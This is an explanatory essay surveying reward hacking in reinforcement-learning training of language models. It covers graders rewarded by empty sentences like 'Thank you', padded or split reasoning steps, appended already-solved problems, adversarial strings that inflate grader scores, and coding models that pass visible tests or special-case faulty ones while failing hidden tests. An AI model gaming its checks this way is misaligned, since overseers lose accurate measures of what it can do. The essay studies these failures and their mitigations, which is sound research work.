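With language models, partial credit often depends on how an answer looks. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) had one language model write 50 extra rewards for training another, which had three billion parameters, to solve school maths problems. They tested each extra reward alongside three fixed ones. Two were for formatting, and the third gave 3 points for a correct answer and −1.5 for a wrong one, with some credit for near misses. A model trained with only the fixed rewards got 43.8 per cent of test problems right.

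Three of the extra rewards ruined the training:

| Extra reward | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| 5 points for a correct answer with at most 30 words of reasoning, less for longer reasoning | 3.0% |
| −1 if the correct answer appears in the reasoning, otherwise 1 | 5.5% |
| 3 points for 100 to 400 characters of reasoning, otherwise −1 | 9.4% |

Ahmadi and colleagues blame harsh penalties that don't depend on correctness and dominate before the model has found good behaviour. The length reward fits this explanation. A correct answer with overlong reasoning earned 3 − 1 = 2 points, while a wrong answer with reasoning of the approved length earned −1.5 + 3 = 1.5. A model that always kept to the approved length but was right only 9.4 per cent of the time would average about 1.9 points, almost as much as one that solved every problem but always wrote too much.

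It doesn't fit the bonus for brevity, which did depend on a correct answer. Leaving aside formatting and near misses, a model that was right 3 per cent of the time would average at most −1.2 points, even if it earned the full bonus for every correct answer. A model that was right 43.8 per cent of the time and never earned the bonus would average about 0.5. So the trained model scored badly even on the reward it was trained on. Ahmadi and colleagues suggest that it learned to be brief before it learned to solve problems, and that correct answers were then too rare to reverse this.

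Other bonuses for form worked well. The best extra reward gave up to 3 points for writing at least three lines of reasoning, without checking what they said, and accuracy rose to 64.9 per cent. The trained model did not appear to exploit this reward by padding its reasoning with empty lines. It averaged about six lines, and its correct answers had more lines and more arithmetic than its wrong ones. Training lasted only 500 steps, so a longer run might still have led to padding.

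### Graders that score each step

A more ambitious kind of partial credit uses a process reward model, a neural network that scores each step of a solution. In principle, this rewards a language model for good reasoning even when its final answer is wrong.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when such scores are the only reward. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from the AIME maths competition. With a step grader called Skywork, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded about 4 per cent. With a grader from the Qwen family, the reward reached its maximum of 1 within 100 training steps, but accuracy fell to zero and the model's entire output became "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

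The Qwen grader checks each step for mistakes, and the reward was the lowest step score. A sentence with no mathematics contains no mistakes, so it received a perfect score. The Skywork grader instead estimates the chance of success, and it encouraged elaborate but faulty reasoning. When Tiwari and colleagues reworded the resulting solutions without changing the mathematics, the average score dropped from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained model scored 0.246, so about 43 per cent of the improvement came from style.

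A grader could resist one kind of attack and still be vulnerable to another. Tiwari and colleagues also searched directly for 100-token strings that would raise the scores of faulty solutions. The strings raised the small Skywork grader's average score from 0.24 to 0.95 but lowered the Qwen grader's, even though ordinary training had broken the Qwen grader almost immediately.

Models can also exploit the way a training program combines step scores. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, tried a reward that weighted the grader's final verdict at 60 per cent and the share of steps marked correct at 40 per cent. The model learned to split simple operations into many small steps, and one solution grew from 19 steps to 39.

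If both versions are wrong overall and contain three bad steps, splitting raises the reward only from 0.34 to 0.37. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so if half of a group is padded in this way, the padded answers get +1 and the others −1, the same as if half had been right and half wrong.

Another version divided each step's reward by the number of steps, and the model then put its whole solution into one step. When the format was unrestricted, the model ended its answer with an unrelated problem it had already solved. The grader judged the added problem and gave full marks, while accuracy on the test problems fell almost to zero.

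Problems like these had already led the Chinese company DeepSeek to avoid learned graders for reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its report on training its reasoning models, says such graders were prone to reward hacking in large-scale training and expensive to retrain. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes further reasons from the original report, including that it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to judge whether a step is correct. DeepSeek instead trained R1-Zero with rule-based rewards for correct answers and proper formatting. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, but R1-Zero was a large model that could already solve some of the problems before this training.

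Later work found ways to make step graders more useful. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) traced part of the problem to adding up the step scores. Suppose a planning step scores 0.8 and a wrong calculation scores −0.5. Three planning steps score 2.4 in total, but following them with three wrong calculations lowers the total to 0.9. The model therefore learns to write longer plans without solving anything.

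Cheng and colleagues based the reward on the worst step instead, so extra planning earned nothing more. They also tried adding a check of the final answer on a tenth of the problems. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Reward | Average score on five benchmarks | Course of training |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.5% | – |
| Final answer only | 48.3% | Stable |
| Sum of step scores | About 30% at step 80 | Collapsed at step 25 |
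| Worst step | 49.3% | Reward hacking from step 270 |
| Worst step, plus answer checks on 10% of problems | 53.3% | Stable |

Scoring by the worst step only delayed the hacking, because an answer with no real steps has no bad step to penalise. The model eventually produced replies such as "Thank you" and "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. The 49.3 per cent comes from the best version saved during training. The answer checks removed the incentive for such replies on some problems, which was enough to keep training stable in the run that used them. Nearly all of that run's 5-point advantage over answer-only training came from one benchmark, but two other models also improved by about 3 to 4 points on average.

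Rahman and colleagues had their grader explain its judgement of each step but used only the grader's final verdict as the reward. They gave no reward to responses that contained more than one solution or any text after the answer. The trained model averaged 47.4 per cent on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9 per cent for a model trained on the known correct answers. A step grader can therefore be useful when the model has few ways to manipulate the scores.

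### Tests that a wrong program can pass

Checking only the result, as DeepSeek chose to do, is not necessarily safe, because a success check can be wrong too. For code, the check usually consists of tests that cover only some of what the program should do.

In seven of ten training runs in *hacktrace* (2026), the model ended up passing the visible tests at least 90 per cent of the time but the full set only about 2 per cent of the time. Two more runs collapsed, and in the last the model did not cheat but solved nothing. In another ten runs, with a different value of one training parameter, seven models did not cheat and passed the full set between 23 and 45 per cent of the time. These models scored much lower on the visible tests than the cheating ones, so anyone choosing by visible score would have picked a model that cheated.

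*SpecBench* (2026) measures a similar gap in coding agents on 30 tasks, from writing a JSON parser to building an operating system kernel. The visible tests check each feature separately, and the hidden tests combine features as a real user would. The gap between the two pass rates grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the amount of code. *SpecBench* treats this gap as reward hacking, although some of it may come from unintentional errors in combining features.

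Tests can also contradict the task. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) uses a program that has to recognise palindromes while ignoring capitals and punctuation. One of the five tests requires the program to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama", which is a palindrome under those rules. The program can therefore pass all five tests only by breaking the instructions.

The agents in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) faced similarly faulty tests. Their instructions told them not to write special cases for the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An automatic check graded each submission by whether its code passed the visible tests, so it rejected correct solutions and accepted code that just returned the answer the faulty test expected. The models had already been trained, so the experiment measures how readily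 they exploit a bad test, not what training on one would teach them.

Checks on the final answer have a related weakness in science and maths. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) describes models that guess an answer and then verify it instead of deriving it. The researchers suspect that training on final answers encourages this, because a guess sometimes earns reward and giving up never does, but they haven't tested that explanation. Guessing counts as cheating only if the designer wants a derivation, which the reward doesn't measure. If the designer wants only the right number, the reward is still faithful to the task.

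### When each kind of flaw takes effect

A dense proxy reward can mislead an agent from its first attempts. A clumsy push that tips a brick changes the height of its underside, and an untrained language model's solutions already differ in style, so training can reinforce some attempts over others before the agent has ever succeeded.

A flawed success check gives no reward for getting close to an exploit, so it causes no harm until the agent passes the check without doing the task. Large training runs make this likely. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step, or about 5.3 million answers. An exploit that appeared once in a million answers would occur about five times. If every other answer to the same question was wrong, GRPO would reinforce the exploit as strongly as a lone correct answer.

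The danger is greatest on tasks the agent can't do honestly. Suppose 5 per cent of attempts succeed honestly and 0.01 per cent exploit the test. The reward treats both alike, and if both are equally easy to reinforce, honest successes will remain about 500 times as common. If no attempt succeeds honestly, only the exploit is rewarded, so it is all the agent can learn. This may help to explain why all the commercial coding agents tested in *EvilGenie* (2025) gamed the tests far more often on ambiguous problems, where a reasonable solution might not pass. However, only nine problems were ambiguous, while 145 were unambiguous.

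A stronger learner makes either kind of flaw more serious. Krakovna and colleagues note that a very good algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a weaker one would miss. A success check that caused no trouble with one model may therefore fail with its successor. In a single run reported by Rahman and colleagues, a grader that judged only whether the whole answer was correct worked smoothly until about step 400, when the model learned to exploit it and training suddenly collapsed.

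### Partial credit only for successful attempts

One way to limit the damage from a step grader is to count its scores only when the attempt succeeds. *ReCode* (2025), a method for training models to write code, uses

reward = format reward + test result + (test result × reasoning score),

where the test result is 1 if the code passes and 0 if it fails. Polishing the reasoning of a failed program then earns nothing. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists another coding method, Posterior-GRPO, that does the same.

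*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) compares three versions of this idea for a model that writes tests to expose bugs. Each test has to predict the correct output and trigger the bug. Step scores always count in the first version, count only if the test meets at least one requirement in the second, and count only if it meets both in the third. The researchers chose the third because a model that always receives step scores can earn them with empty reasoning templates that don't improve the test.

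This protects the ranking of individual attempts but not necessarily the ranking of policies. Leaving out the format reward, the expected return is

p × (1 + average reasoning score of successful attempts).

If reasoning scores range from 0 to 1, a policy that succeeds 60 per cent of the time with perfect scores has an expected return of 1.2, while one that succeeds 90 per cent of the time with an average score of 0.2 has only 1.08. Capping the reasoning score at 0.1 would limit the problem, because a policy could then outrank another only if its success rate was at least about 91 per cent of the other's. The brevity bonus in Ahmadi and colleagues' experiment also depended on correct answers, but it was larger than the reward for the answer.

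Making partial credit depend on success also removes its main advantage for a learner that never succeeds. If every program in a group fails, the reasoning scores have no effect. The method is useful later, when every program passes and the test result alone no longer distinguishes them.

### Fading partial credit and keeping a separate score

Fading out the partial credit would keep it available early in training, when successes are rare, but the evidence for this is mixed. *AtomicRL* gradually reduces its dense reward so that it doesn't distract a robot from finishing the task, whereas the game scores of Forbes and colleagues' agents collapsed as their novelty bonus faded. Fading also requires the agent to start completing the task before the credit runs out, and it can't undo a collapse like those with the Qwen grader or the summed step scores, which came within the first 100 training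 steps.

For general questions with no checkable answer, DeepSeek trained R1 with a reward from a learned model of human preferences. It used this reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second stage of reinforcement learning, because it had found that longer training on it could lead to reward hacking. Adding such a reward late makes sense when a model already has the necessary skills and the reward only has to adjust them, but it wouldn't help a model get its first success.

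Designers can measure an agent's success separately from the reward it trains on. Cheng and colleagues recorded how often answers were correct even when they trained only on step scores. At training step 270, the step-based reward was rising while the number of correct answers fell sharply, so they could tell that the model was exploiting the grader and could use a version saved earlier. This monitoring requires known answers for only a sample of problems, and it doesn't change what the agent learns.

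The separate measure has to detect failures that the training reward misses. Two of the cheating models in the *hacktrace* runs would have had perfect scores if they had been graded only on the visible tests.
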